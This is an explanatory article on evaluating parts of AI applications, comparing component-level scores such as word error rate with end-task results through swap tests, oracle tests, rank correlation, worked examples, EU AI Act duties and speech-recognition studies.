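# Intrinsic, extrinsic and comparative evaluation of AI components

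## Components, applications and the three kinds of evaluation

Evaluating AI components means measuring how well each part of an AI application works and how much it contributes to the result. Most AI products have several parts. A voice assistant uses one model to turn speech into text and another to work out the request, then calls a separate program to carry it out. A chatbot that answers questions about a company's files searches the files, then passes what it found to a language model, which writes the reply. Engineers can test one part alone, test the whole product with one part changed, or test rival parts against each other, and these methods can lead them to choose different parts.

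A component is one replaceable part of an AI application, with a defined input and output. The speech recogniser in the voice assistant, for example, takes in sound and produces text. An application is the whole chain of components that performs the end task, which is the job a user wants done. A component is downstream of another if it comes later in the chain and so depends on the other's output. Research papers now often call such an application a "compound AI system". The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses the term for any system in which several interacting components handle a task, including chains of language-model calls and teams of AI agents.

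The boundary between components depends on who is looking. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service, which may look like a single component to an outsider. People with internal access see a language model, filters that process the model's output, queues for human review and layers of customisation. A company may also sell as a finished application something that another company treats as a component.

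### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Intrinsic evaluation scores a component's output directly, usually against reference answers. Extrinsic evaluation scores a component by how much it changes the application's result on the end task.

Resnik and Lin (2010) illustrate intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation with a search engine in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, a textbook chapter on natural language processing. One of the engine's components breaks each sentence into triples of subject, relation and object, so that a question about when Edison patented the light bulb can match a document that mentions "Thomas Edison's patent". For an intrinsic evaluation of this analyser, people write down the correct triples for a sample of sentences. The score combines recall (the share of the correct triples that the analyser produced) with precision (the share of the triples it produced that are correct).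 An extrinsic evaluation needs a different test set, made up of users' questions and the answers the engine should return. The testers run the engine with the analyser and without it, or with another analyser in its place, and score the analyser by the difference in the quality of the search results.

Extrinsic evaluation takes more work, because evaluators must build or borrow the whole application and often recruit users. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, observes that academic laboratories often cannot do this and use intrinsic scores as an approximation. The quality of that approximation varies, and Poliak lists finding intrinsic tests whose results track extrinsic ones as an open problem in the field.

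The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" go back to *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, a 1993 Cambridge technical report by Galliers and Spärck Jones. *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, a short paper by Spärck Jones based on that report, lists "intrinsic or extrinsic" among the choices an evaluator makes before any test. *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Hirschman and Thompson that also sorts evaluations by three purposes, applies the terms to components. Intrinsic evaluation is about how a component works in its own terms, and extrinsic evaluation is about what it contributes to the whole system.

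In the Cambridge usage, whether a measure is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what counts as the system under test. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, the summary of a workshop talk by Karen Sparck Jones, quotes an example about translation software. For the software alone, translation quality is intrinsic, and how easily human editors can correct the translation is extrinsic. If the system includes the editors, the speed at which they and the software finish a translation becomes intrinsic. Likewise, in any chain of components, an end-task score is extrinsic for a component and intrinsic for the whole application.

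### Comparative evaluation

Comparative evaluation here means scoring several systems on the same inputs under the same rules in order to rank them. For example, in the Text Retrieval Conferences, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran in the 1990s, the institute supplied the test inputs and the answers, and each team brought its own search engine. *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* (Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter, 1995) describes such contests as keeping the task and its surroundings the same for every team, while the methods and software differ. Common inputs matter because some inputs are harder than others, and a system tested on easier ones would look better than it is.

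Comparative evaluation can also mean a procedure more clearly called a preference test, in which people look at two or more outputs for the same input and choose the one they prefer. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation* mentions such a test for programs that summarise documents. Judges received summaries from several programs and picked the one that best represented the original. Members of the workshop objected that judges might weigh the presence or absence of some detail differently, and so skew the result.

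A comparison needs a score, which may be intrinsic or extrinsic. Ranking ten speech recognisers by how many words they get wrong is comparative and intrinsic. Ranking the same ten by how many requests the voice assistant completes with each of them is comparative and extrinsic. Testing one recogniser against a fixed pass mark for word errors is intrinsic but not comparative. Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation differ in what they score, while comparative evaluation is defined by ranking, so a single study can combine two of the three kinds.

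### How a better component can make a worse application

In an invented example, a company receives invoices on paper. A program called a document reader turns each scanned page into fields such as payee, amount and comments, and passes them to a payments program, which sends the money. The company has two document readers to choose from. Reader A misreads 3 fields in every 100, all of them payment amounts. Reader B misreads 6 fields in every 100, of which one is a payment amount and five are free-text comments. The payments program doesn't use the comments.

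| Per 100 fields | Reader A | Reader B | Wrong payments per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread amounts | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Misread comments | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All misread fields (component score) | 3 | 6 | |
| Wrong payments (end task) | 3 | 1 | |

Reader A has half the error rate of the other reader but causes three times as many wrong payments. Both results are correct, because the component score counts every misread field equally and only some of those fields matter to the company.

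To put this generally, sort a component's errors into types and number the types k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write rₖ for the rate at which the component makes errors of type k, and hₖ for the harm per error, the average end-task loss that one error of that type causes. The component's total error rate E and the application's end-task loss L are then

E = Σ rₖ

L ≈ Σ rₖ hₖ

where Σ means a sum over all the types. Dividing the loss by the error rate gives the average harm of this component's errors, H = L / E, which depends on the mix of errors as well as on the harms. Reader A has H = 1, because each of its errors spoils a payment. Reader B has H = 1/6. Since L = E × H, the component with the lower error rate also gives the lower loss only if its advantage in E is larger than its disadvantage in H. Reader A would have to get below one misread amount per 100 fields before it beat Reader B.

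Either of two conditions guarantees that E and L rank any two components in the same order. The first is that all errors do equal harm. If hₖ has the same value h for every type, then L = hE, so fewer errors always mean less loss. The second is that both components make the same mix of errors, for example with amounts making up a third of the errors for each reader. H is then the same for both, so loss is again proportional to the error rate. Both conditions also assume that the harms do not change when one component replaces the other.

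These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A reader that makes no more errors of any type than its rival, and fewer of some harmful type, does better whatever the harms are, provided that the harms stay fixed and no error is beneficial. A moderate difference in harm between error types may also leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose a misread comment also has a cost, because a clerk has to sort it out. Reader B's loss is then 1 + 5h, where h is the cost of a misread comment as a fraction of the cost of a wrong payment, and Reader A again has the lower loss when h is above 0.4.

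Neither condition can be assumed. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* points out that an update that lowers a model's overall error rate can also change the mix of errors, and the new errors can disrupt software built on the model. For example, customers' programs may start to malfunction after the provider of an image-recognition service updates its model.

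The sum Σ rₖhₖ is also only approximate, since it treats the harm from each error as independent of the other errors. Resnik and Lin describe departures in both directions. Errors can multiply in a chain where each stage depends on the one before. If four stages each get 90% of cases right, and any mistake makes the final result wrong, the chain gets only about 66% right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In other systems, a later stage makes up for a poor earlier one. Their example is a search engine that takes a query in one language and finds documents in another. Its translation component did little better than word-for-word translation, which is poor by human standards, yet such engines worked about as well as engines operating in a single language. Queries and documents contain several words for the same idea, so one bad translation seldom stops the engine from finding a document, and the harm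 per error was close to zero.

### Swap tests

To measure harm directly, testers change something in the application and measure the effect on the end task. In a swap test, they replace only one component, then decide whether to retrain the later stages. A downstream model trained on the old component's output can perform worse with a new component simply because its output is different. Testing without retraining shows the effect of installing the new component immediately. Retraining takes more work, but it shows the component's effect once the rest of the application has adjusted to it.

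Retraining does not remove the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on a system that finds cars and pedestrians in images from a pair of cameras. The system's first component estimates how far away each point in the scene is. A new version of this estimator lowered its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but car detection got worse, even after retraining the detectors that depend on the estimator. Average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another. These drops are small, but a real improvement in the component should have raised the scores.

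Wu and colleagues traced the fall to the new estimator's lower accuracy beyond 20 metres, where most cars in the data are. It was more accurate within 20 metres. In terms of the formula, the total error rate went down, but a larger share of the errors were the kind that hurt car detection.

For pedestrians, the new estimator lowered one detector's score from 34.42 to 27.64 and barely changed the other's, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimator was better. The drop probably occurred because the detector's training had included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained on nearby pedestrians only, the new estimator improved both detectors' scores. The detector that had done worse now scored 34.20 with the new estimator, compared with 30.53 with the old one. The harm per error thus depended on how the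 next stage was trained, so a fixed hₖ is an idealisation.

The harm also depends on which model comes next. In *CAFE*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) built an application that answers questions from a pool of about 500 text passages. They tested all 18 combinations of three ways of searching the pool (one of them no search), three language models and an optional last step. Each combination answered the same 50 questions, and a separate model graded every answer from 0 to 2. Going from no search to the best search raised the average grade by 1.23 points with the smallest language model and by 0.65 with the largest, which could answer more from memory. A tester who used only one language model would have found only one of these gains and taken it for the value of the search component. The optional last step was a dummy that returned the answer unchanged, and the analysis correctly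 found no effect for it. Fifty questions is a small sample, but a gap this large between the two models is hard to attribute to chance.

In extreme cases, a swap test shows no gain from a much better component. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, studied a two-step application in which one language model finds a given entry in a long table and another solves the small arithmetic problem in it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did both steps, replacing it in only one of them did not improve the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the entry every time, but GPT-4o mini still got the arithmetic wrong, so the final answers were no better. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet finding the entry and Gemini 1.5 Pro solving the problem, the application answered every question correctly, whereas the best single model in both steps answered 30% correctly.

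Chen and colleagues also worked out that a builder can choose the best model for each step separately, without testing every combination, if three conditions hold: the application does better whenever its steps do, the ranking of models for one step is the same whichever models fill the others, and a better model in one step never makes another step perform worse. They concede that the last two conditions do not always hold in practice. To handle such cases, their search method asks a language model to judge how well each step did its own job, in effect using an intrinsic score to continue an extrinsic search that has got stuck.

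### Oracle tests

An oracle test gives a stage perfect input to measure how much of the end-task loss comes from earlier stages. Resnik and Lin describe the classic version for a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence and needs to know which words are nouns, verbs and so on. Testers run the parser once on labels from a real labelling program, errors included, and once on labels made by hand. The parser's improvement with the hand-made labels is the loss that the labelling program caused. Resnik and Lin also suggest gradually adding errors to the perfect labels to see how the parser responds. Adding one type of error at a known rate gives an estimate of hₖ.

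Wu and colleagues also tested the car detector with an oracle, which replaced the estimated distances with perfect ones. The detector's score rose from 39.91 to 68.06, so distance errors had lowered its score by about 28 points, far more than the 1.16 points it lost in the swap. The oracle score is an upper limit on what a better distance estimator could do for that detector, but it doesn't show how hard that limit would be to approach.

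Oracle tests can also show which component caused a failure. An end-to-end score shows that something failed but not which part to fix, a problem raised in *Position* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for coding agents. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) had human workers correct the output of one component of an image-captioning system, then measured how much this would improve the final captions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of AI agents that navigate by sight and written instructions, automated the repairs. When an agent failed, the study's software identified the stage responsible (perception, memory, planning or decision) and replaced that stage's output with the expected one. This repaired between 81.30% and 96.69% of the failures. The rates were lower for the three earlier stages, where an error can cause problems in several places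 before it is corrected, than for decision, the last stage.

### Rank correlation, across systems and within one

Swap and oracle tests deal with one component at a time. To find out whether a component score is a good guide in general, researchers collect many components, score each one both ways and compare the two rankings. A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how far two scores put the same systems in the same order: 1 means the same order, -1 the reverse, and 0 no relation. The usual version is Spearman's coefficient, written ρ. For n systems without ties,

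ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Suppose five document readers stand 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by component score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by wrong payments. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. That sounds high, but with only five systems, orders drawn at random would reach 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries. Studies with a handful of systems deserve caution for this reason.

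The coefficient also depends on which systems are in the pool. Lukassen and colleagues split their 50 questions at random into two halves, ranked the 18 versions of their application on each half, and found an average agreement of 0.91 between the rankings. Because the end-task ranking changes with the questions, even a flawless component score would fall somewhat short of 1. The rankings disagreed about the best versions, which were nearly tied. A pool that ranges from very bad to very good will produce a high ρ, but that may be little help in choosing between the top two systems.

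Finally, researchers can look for agreement between component and end-task results at two levels. A system-level comparison checks whether the average component and end-task scores agree across several systems. An item-level comparison checks, within one system, whether the end task fails on the cases where the component did badly. The two can give different results, as the invented readers show. Within Reader A, every misread field leads to a wrong payment, so the item-level link is perfect. Within Reader B it is weak, since five errors in six are harmless. The component score ranks these two readers in the wrong order. Yet if the company compared ten readers that all had Reader B's mix of errors, the component score would rank them correctly, sampling noise aside, even though most of each reader's errors were harmless. The company needs the system-level result to choose which reader to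 buy, and the item-level result to decide which invoices a clerk should check by hand once it has bought one.

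## Who needs which evaluation

The right evaluation depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding. The engineers who built the two document readers need different information from an evaluation than the company buying one does. For example, the engineers need to know why Reader B garbles comments.

Hirschman and Thompson sort evaluations by their goal. An adequacy evaluation determines whether a system is fit for someone's purpose, how well it will do the job and at what cost. Consumer organisations do this for cars and household appliances, and publish comparisons to help readers choose. A diagnostic evaluation shows where a system succeeds and fails across the kinds of input it might receive. Testers usually do this with a test suite, a collection of examples that covers those kinds one by one. A suite for a grammar program, for instance, contains the constructions of the language,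 their most important combinations, and perhaps some ungrammatical sentences labelled as such. A performance evaluation measures a specific property, such as accuracy or speed, to compare rival systems or successive versions of one system.

Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation are methods, so they do not match these goals one to one. Still, most diagnostic and performance tests of a component are intrinsic, while judging whether a component is adequate requires knowing the application it will serve.

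### What each party has to decide

Diagnostic evaluation is the best way for a component's developer to decide what to fix next. Developers rerun the same test suite after every change, a practice called regression testing, to check that the change did what they intended and broke nothing else. The suite's pass rate should not be treated as a measure of quality because, as Hirschman and Thompson point out, a suite may not reflect how often each kind of input occurs in use. If an update to a grammar program fixes twenty rare constructions but breaks one that appears in every tenth sentence, the pass rate goes up and users are worse off. To set priorities, the developer needs to know both how often each error occurs in use and how much harm it does.

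An integrator, who builds an application out of components, has to choose which ones to use. A swap test inside the integrator's own application is a direct way to choose. Published rankings of components help in drawing up a shortlist, but simply taking the top entry can be a mistake, as the example of the two document readers showed. A good component also doesn't guarantee a good application. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that recognises objects while a self-driving car parks. Testing the model does not establish that the car is safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

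Buyers and deployers of a finished application usually cannot change its components, so component scores have little bearing on their choice. They need an adequacy evaluation on their own inputs, with costs included. Working out what they need can take considerable effort, and the deciding feature may be one that standard tests ignore. Hirschman and Thompson give the example of how easily a customer can adapt the system. Many buyers rely on the maker's tests instead, but Xia and colleagues warn that makers tend to run these without involving deployers and so may miss problems that affect users.

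Repeated performance evaluations on a common task help a research funder decide whether a field is advancing, because the test stays the same from year to year. Hirschman and Thompson report that the word error rate of speech recognisers halved every two years for six years, an eightfold fall that funders could not have seen without such tests. They also list drawbacks: the evaluations take time away from research, teams may prefer safe methods that score well to riskier ideas, and a team's rank depends partly on how much work it put in.

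Funders make a mistake when they treat progress on a component as progress in its use. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, argued that the US government's speech-recognition contests rested on an unstated assumption that better performance on a subtask leads to better performance on the overall task. Her advice was "Don't look at the system, look at its role". Even a score for a whole search engine can leave out a lot. In one of her examples, two engines return the same two relevant documents at ranks 5 and 10, but in opposite orders. One document is mainly about printing and the other mainly about lasers, though their useful paragraphs are very similar. The engines get equal scores at rank 10, but readers going down the two lists would have learned different things.

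A regulator or auditor has to decide whether an application is safe in use. This calls for an adequacy evaluation on behalf of people who may never have chosen the application, such as a job applicant rejected by a program. Xia and colleagues treat these people as a separate party, which they call "affected entities". An average score can mislead a regulator, because an application that is right 99% of the time may still fail in a way the law forbids.

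### PlanS, one program with two evaluations

In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, Sparck Jones showed how such differences shape a test, using an imaginary program, PlanS, that teaches architecture students to design houses. A teacher sets requirements, such as four bedrooms, a tiled roof and a cost below $100,000. The student draws a plan in a graphics window and can type questions in ordinary English, for instance about the price of bricks. PlanS criticises the plan, perhaps for having only three bedrooms, and offers its own version. The student can then try again.

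Before designing any test, Sparck Jones asks why the evaluation is being done, what it should find out, whose interest prompts it and who will read the findings. She answers these questions once for the program together with its students and once for the English-language interface alone.

| | Program plus students | Language interface alone |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Check that PlanS teaches effectively | Check that typed English suits PlanS best |
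| Goal | Find out whether students grasp planning concepts quickly | Find out whether the interface beats a menu |
| Whose interest | The head of department | The teachers |
| Who reads the findings | All the teaching staff | The teachers |
| Yardstick | Times of last year's best students | The same problems, done with a menu |
| Measure | Time to reach an acceptable plan | Judges' ratings of the plans, and students' opinions |
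| Her label | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |

The natural way to evaluate the program plus students would be to compare them with similar students who learn without PlanS, but Sparck Jones assumes that the department cannot arrange this. Testers instead time last year's best students on new problems. They give the current students random sets of those problems on two dates and measure how fast the students reach an acceptable plan, one that breaks no planning rules and has no obvious fault such as a room without a door. The two groups of students differ, so she treats the result as only a first indication. Testers would learn nothing about the language interface, even from a very good result.

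The interface test is motivated by the possibility that menus make students consider a design more fully than free typing does. This swap test takes a lot of work. Testers have to build a menu interface that covers the same concepts, train substitute students so as not to disturb the real ones, and give the substitutes the real students' problems with one interface or the other. Judges then rate the plans on a three-point scale, and the substitutes fill in questionnaires. The results evaluate the interface as a whole, so testers would need many more runs to find out whether its vocabulary or its grammar was at fault. Sparck Jones expects that this would still be hard to establish.

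Her labels depend on where the evaluator draws the boundary of the system, as with the translation software and its human editors. Students take part in both tests, but only the first treats them as part of the system. Learning speed is an intrinsic measure of the program and students together, because teaching is the purpose of that combined system. The quality of the students' plans is an extrinsic measure of the language interface, because the plans lie outside it. An intrinsic test of the interface might count how many typed questions it turned into the correct query, and an extrinsic test of the program and students together might use marks in the final exam.

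### Belz's complaint, and what component scores do well

Belz (2009), in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, complained that virtually all evaluation in language technology had become developer-oriented and intrinsic. A developer-oriented evaluation considers the quality of a system's output, while a user-oriented one also considers processing time, maintenance, and the money and computers available. Most researchers had trained assessors rate the output, or had software or people compare it with reference answers. Belz thought that the field had given up diversity for comparability, and that its tasks were no longer connected to any application.

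Belz also found circular reasoning in how researchers validate automatic scores. They check a score by its correlation with human ratings of quality and blame the score if the two disagree, so no result can show that the ratings are wrong. Yet ratings can be a poor guide to usefulness. In a 2005 experiment that Belz cites, doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but made better diagnoses from the descriptions. She and Albert Gatt had also compared 15 language-generating programs on eight intrinsic measures and three measures of how well people performed a task with the output. The intrinsic measures agreed strongly with one another, but none had a significant positive correlation with task performance, and some correlations were negative.

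This evidence shows that intrinsic scores can fail, but not how often, because Belz chose her examples to make a case. With only 15 programs, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate positive one could have gone unnoticed, though the negative correlations are harder to attribute to the small sample.

Once reference answers exist, a developer can score a new version of a component in minutes and get the same result from the same output, whereas a user trial needs new participants each time. Component scores also help locate faults, which the PlanS interface test could not do. Some components have no direct users. Sparck Jones, who shared much of Belz's view, accepted that testers must evaluate a program's grammatical analysis in some artificial way, because ordinary users never see it.

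Belz answered the usual objection, that extrinsic tests cost too much, by suggesting that researchers validate an intrinsic score once against people's performance on a task and then keep using it. Suppose that a user trial costs $5,000 per system and an automatic score costs $50. Validating the score on ten systems costs $50,000 in trials. Scoring the next 30 versions automatically adds $1,500, compared with $150,000 for 30 more trials, and the savings exceed the cost of validation after 11 versions.

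A validated component score saves work only while the validation holds. In an example Belz gives, audio engineers long treated total harmonic distortion, which measures how much an amplifier alters a sound, as a guide to overall quality. In the 1970s, after amplifiers had improved, it stopped matching expert listeners' judgements. The same can happen to a component score when better components make a different mix of errors, so its users need to repeat the validation from time to time.

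### Testing language-model applications

The argument now extends to applications built on language models. On 8 July 2026 Singapore's AI Safety Institute published *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, guidance for people who test such applications. The institute uses "system" to mean the complete product built around a model. A model may score well on a public leaderboard and still fail once a company connects it to its own data, filters and search tools. The kinds of error also change. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous chatbot may pay the wrong refund.

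The institute's advice amounts to an adequacy evaluation. Evaluators should use the application as its users do, with the real tools and filters or faithful reproductions of them. For example, they should test a medical documentation system on summaries of consultations rather than on multiple-choice questions. They should measure delay and cost per successful task as well as accuracy. The institute sets no universal pass mark. It recommends that evaluators name the failures they will not accept at all, and judge the rest against an earlier version, human performance or similar products.

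Singapore AISI uses component tests for diagnosis. If an application leaks private data, testing the parts and reading the logs can show whether the leak happens when the model uses a tool or when it writes its answer, and so which safeguard needs repair. Evaluators can also check whether an agent with a fixed workflow made its tool calls in the right order, but an open-ended agent may reach the goal by another route, and the same check would then count harmless differences as errors.

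The institute acknowledges that tests this close to one deployment are hard to compare with tests of another, and it calls for shared reporting standards. This is acceptable for a buyer, but not for a funder who wants to compare many systems. The guidance reports no experiments, so it leaves open how often a leaderboard leads a buyer to the wrong model.

### Models and systems in European law

European Union law now distinguishes between AI components and applications. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, an AI model is an essential component of an AI system, but it becomes a system itself only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

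Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text, companies that provide general-purpose models must document their tests of the component and the evaluation results, and the authorities can ask to see this documentation. They must also give companies that plan to build the model into a system enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. *Article 55* also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

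Providers of high-risk systems have duties concerning the application. *Article 9* requires them to test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to its intended purpose. *Article 15* requires them to state its accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions. These requirements are close to an adequacy evaluation, while the duties concerning models lead mostly to intrinsic results. None of these duties expressly requires a swap test, so an integrator choosing between two well-documented models still has to run one. An integrator using an open-source model may have to start without such documentation.

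The two sets of duties also start at different times. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, set the start of the high-risk rules at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing the technical standards. Enforcement for the component therefore began sixteen months before the rules for the first high-risk applications take effect.

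As with PlanS, much depends on where the boundary lies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) observes that the older terms fit today's language models poorly, even though laws assign different obligations to the makers of models and of systems. According to the European Commission, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system because it has some kind of interface, so both sets of rules can apply to it. Supervision also depends on which company built the system. Under the July regulation, the EU's AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group developed both, with some exceptions. National authorities generally supervise systems built by outside companies, so two applications that use the same model for the same job can have different regulators.

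## Speech recognisers: word errors and wrong actions

Developers usually compare speech recognisers by word error rate, an intrinsic measure of mistakes in the transcript. Users care about the end task, such as buying a ticket to the right city. Researchers have measured both error rate and task success since the 1990s. In some studies the word error rate predicted task success well, but in others the recogniser with the lower error rate did worse at the task.

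### Counting word errors

To compute a word error rate, software lines up the recogniser's transcript with a reference transcript and finds the smallest number of one-word changes between them. A change can be a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). If S, D and I are the numbers of each, and the reference has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

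*Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech* (Boros, Eckert and colleagues, 1996) gives examples from a telephone service for train times. A caller says "I want to go to Berlin", and the recogniser produces "want to go to Bonn". One word is missing and one is wrong, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%. The rate would also be 33% for "I wonder go to Berlin", which has "wonder" in place of "want" and is missing one "to". The service can still find the right train from the second transcript, but not from the first, which has the wrong city.

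Some papers report word accuracy instead, which is 100% minus the word error rate. Because insertions count as errors, the word error rate can exceed 100%.

### Normalising the text before scoring

Two correct transcripts can differ in form. For example, someone might say "set the temperature to twenty-two" when the reference spells the number as two words. A recogniser that writes "22" is correct, but one that writes "thirty two" is wrong.

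| Recogniser's output | Word error rate, text as written | Word error rate, numbers as digits |
|---|---|---|
| set the temperature to 22 | 2/6 = 33% | 0/5 = 0% |
| set the temperature to thirty two | 1/6 = 17% | 1/5 = 20% |

If the transcripts are scored as written, the correct one scores twice as badly as the wrong one. Testers therefore first run the output and the reference through a normaliser, a program that rewrites text in a standard form. Turning number words into digits also shortens the reference, here from six words to five, so each remaining error adds more to the error rate.

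The Open ASR Leaderboard is a public ranking of speech recognisers that covered 86 systems in March 2026. Its normaliser removes punctuation and capitalisation, standardises spelling, drops fillers such as "um" and turns number words into digits (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). On short English recordings, the four best systems had average word error rates of 5.42%, 5.47%, 5.52% and 5.63%.

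The treatment of numbers alone can change a score by more than the 0.21 points that separate these four. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, found effects of up to 1 point on speeches from the European Parliament and up to 2 points on Polish parliamentary recordings, which contain more numbers. The treatment of numbers can also reverse a ranking. They compared OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, which mostly writes digits, with the same recogniser given a prompt that led it to write numbers as words. Against English references with spelled-out numbers, the prompted version looked slightly better, with 8.38% word errors versus 8.46%. After they converted the numbers to digits in both the output and the references, the unprompted version was ahead, with 7.87% versus 8.36%. The same reversal occurred on the Polish speeches from the European Parliament.

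Normalisers also introduce errors. The widely used one that OpenAI released with Whisper turns "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", and the mismatch counts as two errors in three words. It converts number words only in English, so differences in how numbers are written are more likely to distort comparisons in other languages.

A recogniser's rank also depends on the recordings. Cohere's system ranked first on the leaderboard for short English clips but had a word error rate of 9.73% on long recordings, where four commercial services did better. The best of these, from ElevenLabs, had a rate of 7.32% but ranked seventh on short clips. Developers may also tune their systems to the public test recordings. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), the maintainers added private recordings in May 2026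 for this reason, though the default ranking still leaves them out. An integrator using the leaderboard to draw up a shortlist should look at results for recordings like their own and ignore differences of a few tenths of a point.

### More word errors, better understanding

Even a carefully normalised word error rate treats all words alike. Wang, Acero and Chelba of Microsoft showed in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (2003) that this can lead a builder to choose the wrong recogniser. They worked with spoken questions about air travel. One program turned the speech into text, and another identified the type of request, such as a search for flights, and its details, called slots, such as the departure city.

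Speech recognisers of the time combined an acoustic model, which scores how well the sound matches each word, with a language model, which scores how likely each sequence of words is. The researchers compared two language models. The first was an ordinary model, trained on 5,798 sentences, that predicted each word from the two before it. The second was the understanding program's own model, trained on about 1,700 sentences labelled with their meanings. It contained ready-made rules for items such as city names and dates, and the researchers had trained it to find the right meaning.

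They ran a swap test on 469 sentences, keeping the understanding program the same. They then repeated it with a better recogniser, which had an acoustic model trained on air-travel recordings and searched more thoroughly for the best transcript.

| Recogniser | Language model | Word errors | Wrong request type | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Ordinary | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Tuned for understanding | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
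| Better | Ordinary | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Better | Tuned for understanding | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| None (perfect transcript) | None | 0% | 2.3% | 5.1% |

With the commercial recogniser, the tuned model made 46% more word errors but got the request type and the slots right more often. This is because its rules protected the names, and most of its errors were in connecting phrases, where it had few examples of each phrase to learn from. For example, a caller said "find me a flight that flies from Memphis to Tacoma", and the tuned model turned "that flies" into "the flights". These were two errors in ten words, but both phrases introduce the details of a flight, so the understanding program still found both cities.

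The ordinary model had no such rules. When a caller asked for the "originating cities for Alaska airlines", it transcribed "Alaska" as "last the", losing the airline's name. In terms of the harm-per-error formula, the tuned model made more errors but fewer harmful ones.

With the better recogniser, the tuned model's advantage in slots almost disappeared. The difference between 8.8% and 9.0% is too small to matter on 469 sentences. Without smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen words, the tuned model's error rate was 10.3%, worse than the ordinary model's. Wang, Acero and Chelba concluded that slot errors follow word errors more closely when word errors are few. A likely reason is that the better acoustic model already recognised most names correctly, so the rules had fewer errors to correct. The rules also caused errors, such as turning "New York City area" into "New York City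 Arizona", because the tuned model had learned that a state often follows a city but not which state New York City is in. For request types, however, the tuned model kept a clear lead.

This result has two limitations. The tuned recogniser shared its model with the understanding program, so it probably made errors that this program could tolerate, and another program might have gained less. The shared model also needed 1,200 seconds to process one second of speech with the better recogniser, compared with 1.5 seconds for the ordinary model. Any live service in 2003 would therefore have had to use the ordinary model, regardless of slot errors.

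### Evidence that word errors predict well

Seven years earlier, Boros and colleagues had found that word errors predicted well how accurately a system understood callers. They used 10,114 utterances from members of the public phoning the train service. They ran one recogniser at six settings of its beam width, which controls how many possible transcripts it keeps under consideration, and passed each set of transcripts to the same understanding program. They scored the program by concept accuracy, which is calculated like word accuracy but counts items of meaning, such as the destination, instead of words.

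As word accuracy rose from 48.8% to 84.9% across six settings of one recogniser, concept accuracy rose almost linearly from 46.7% to 79.8%. Each extra point of word accuracy came with about 0.9 points of concept accuracy. Boros and colleagues attributed this to recognition errors affecting filler words and important words equally. The recogniser probably makes the same mix of errors at all six settings, which is enough for a component score to rank them correctly, whereas Wang, Acero and Chelba compared recognisers with different kinds of language model.

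A larger study, *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data* (Sanders, Le and Garofolo, 2002), analysed calls made in 2000 and 2001 to eight complete telephone systems built by different teams. The callers were paid volunteers planning trips as part of the Communicator programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Task completion fell in a roughly straight line as word errors rose, even at high error rates, although the researchers had expected that it might drop suddenly above some level. Each additional 10 points of word error rate lowered task completion, as judged by experts reading the transcripts, by about 9 points in 2000 and about 7 points in 2001.

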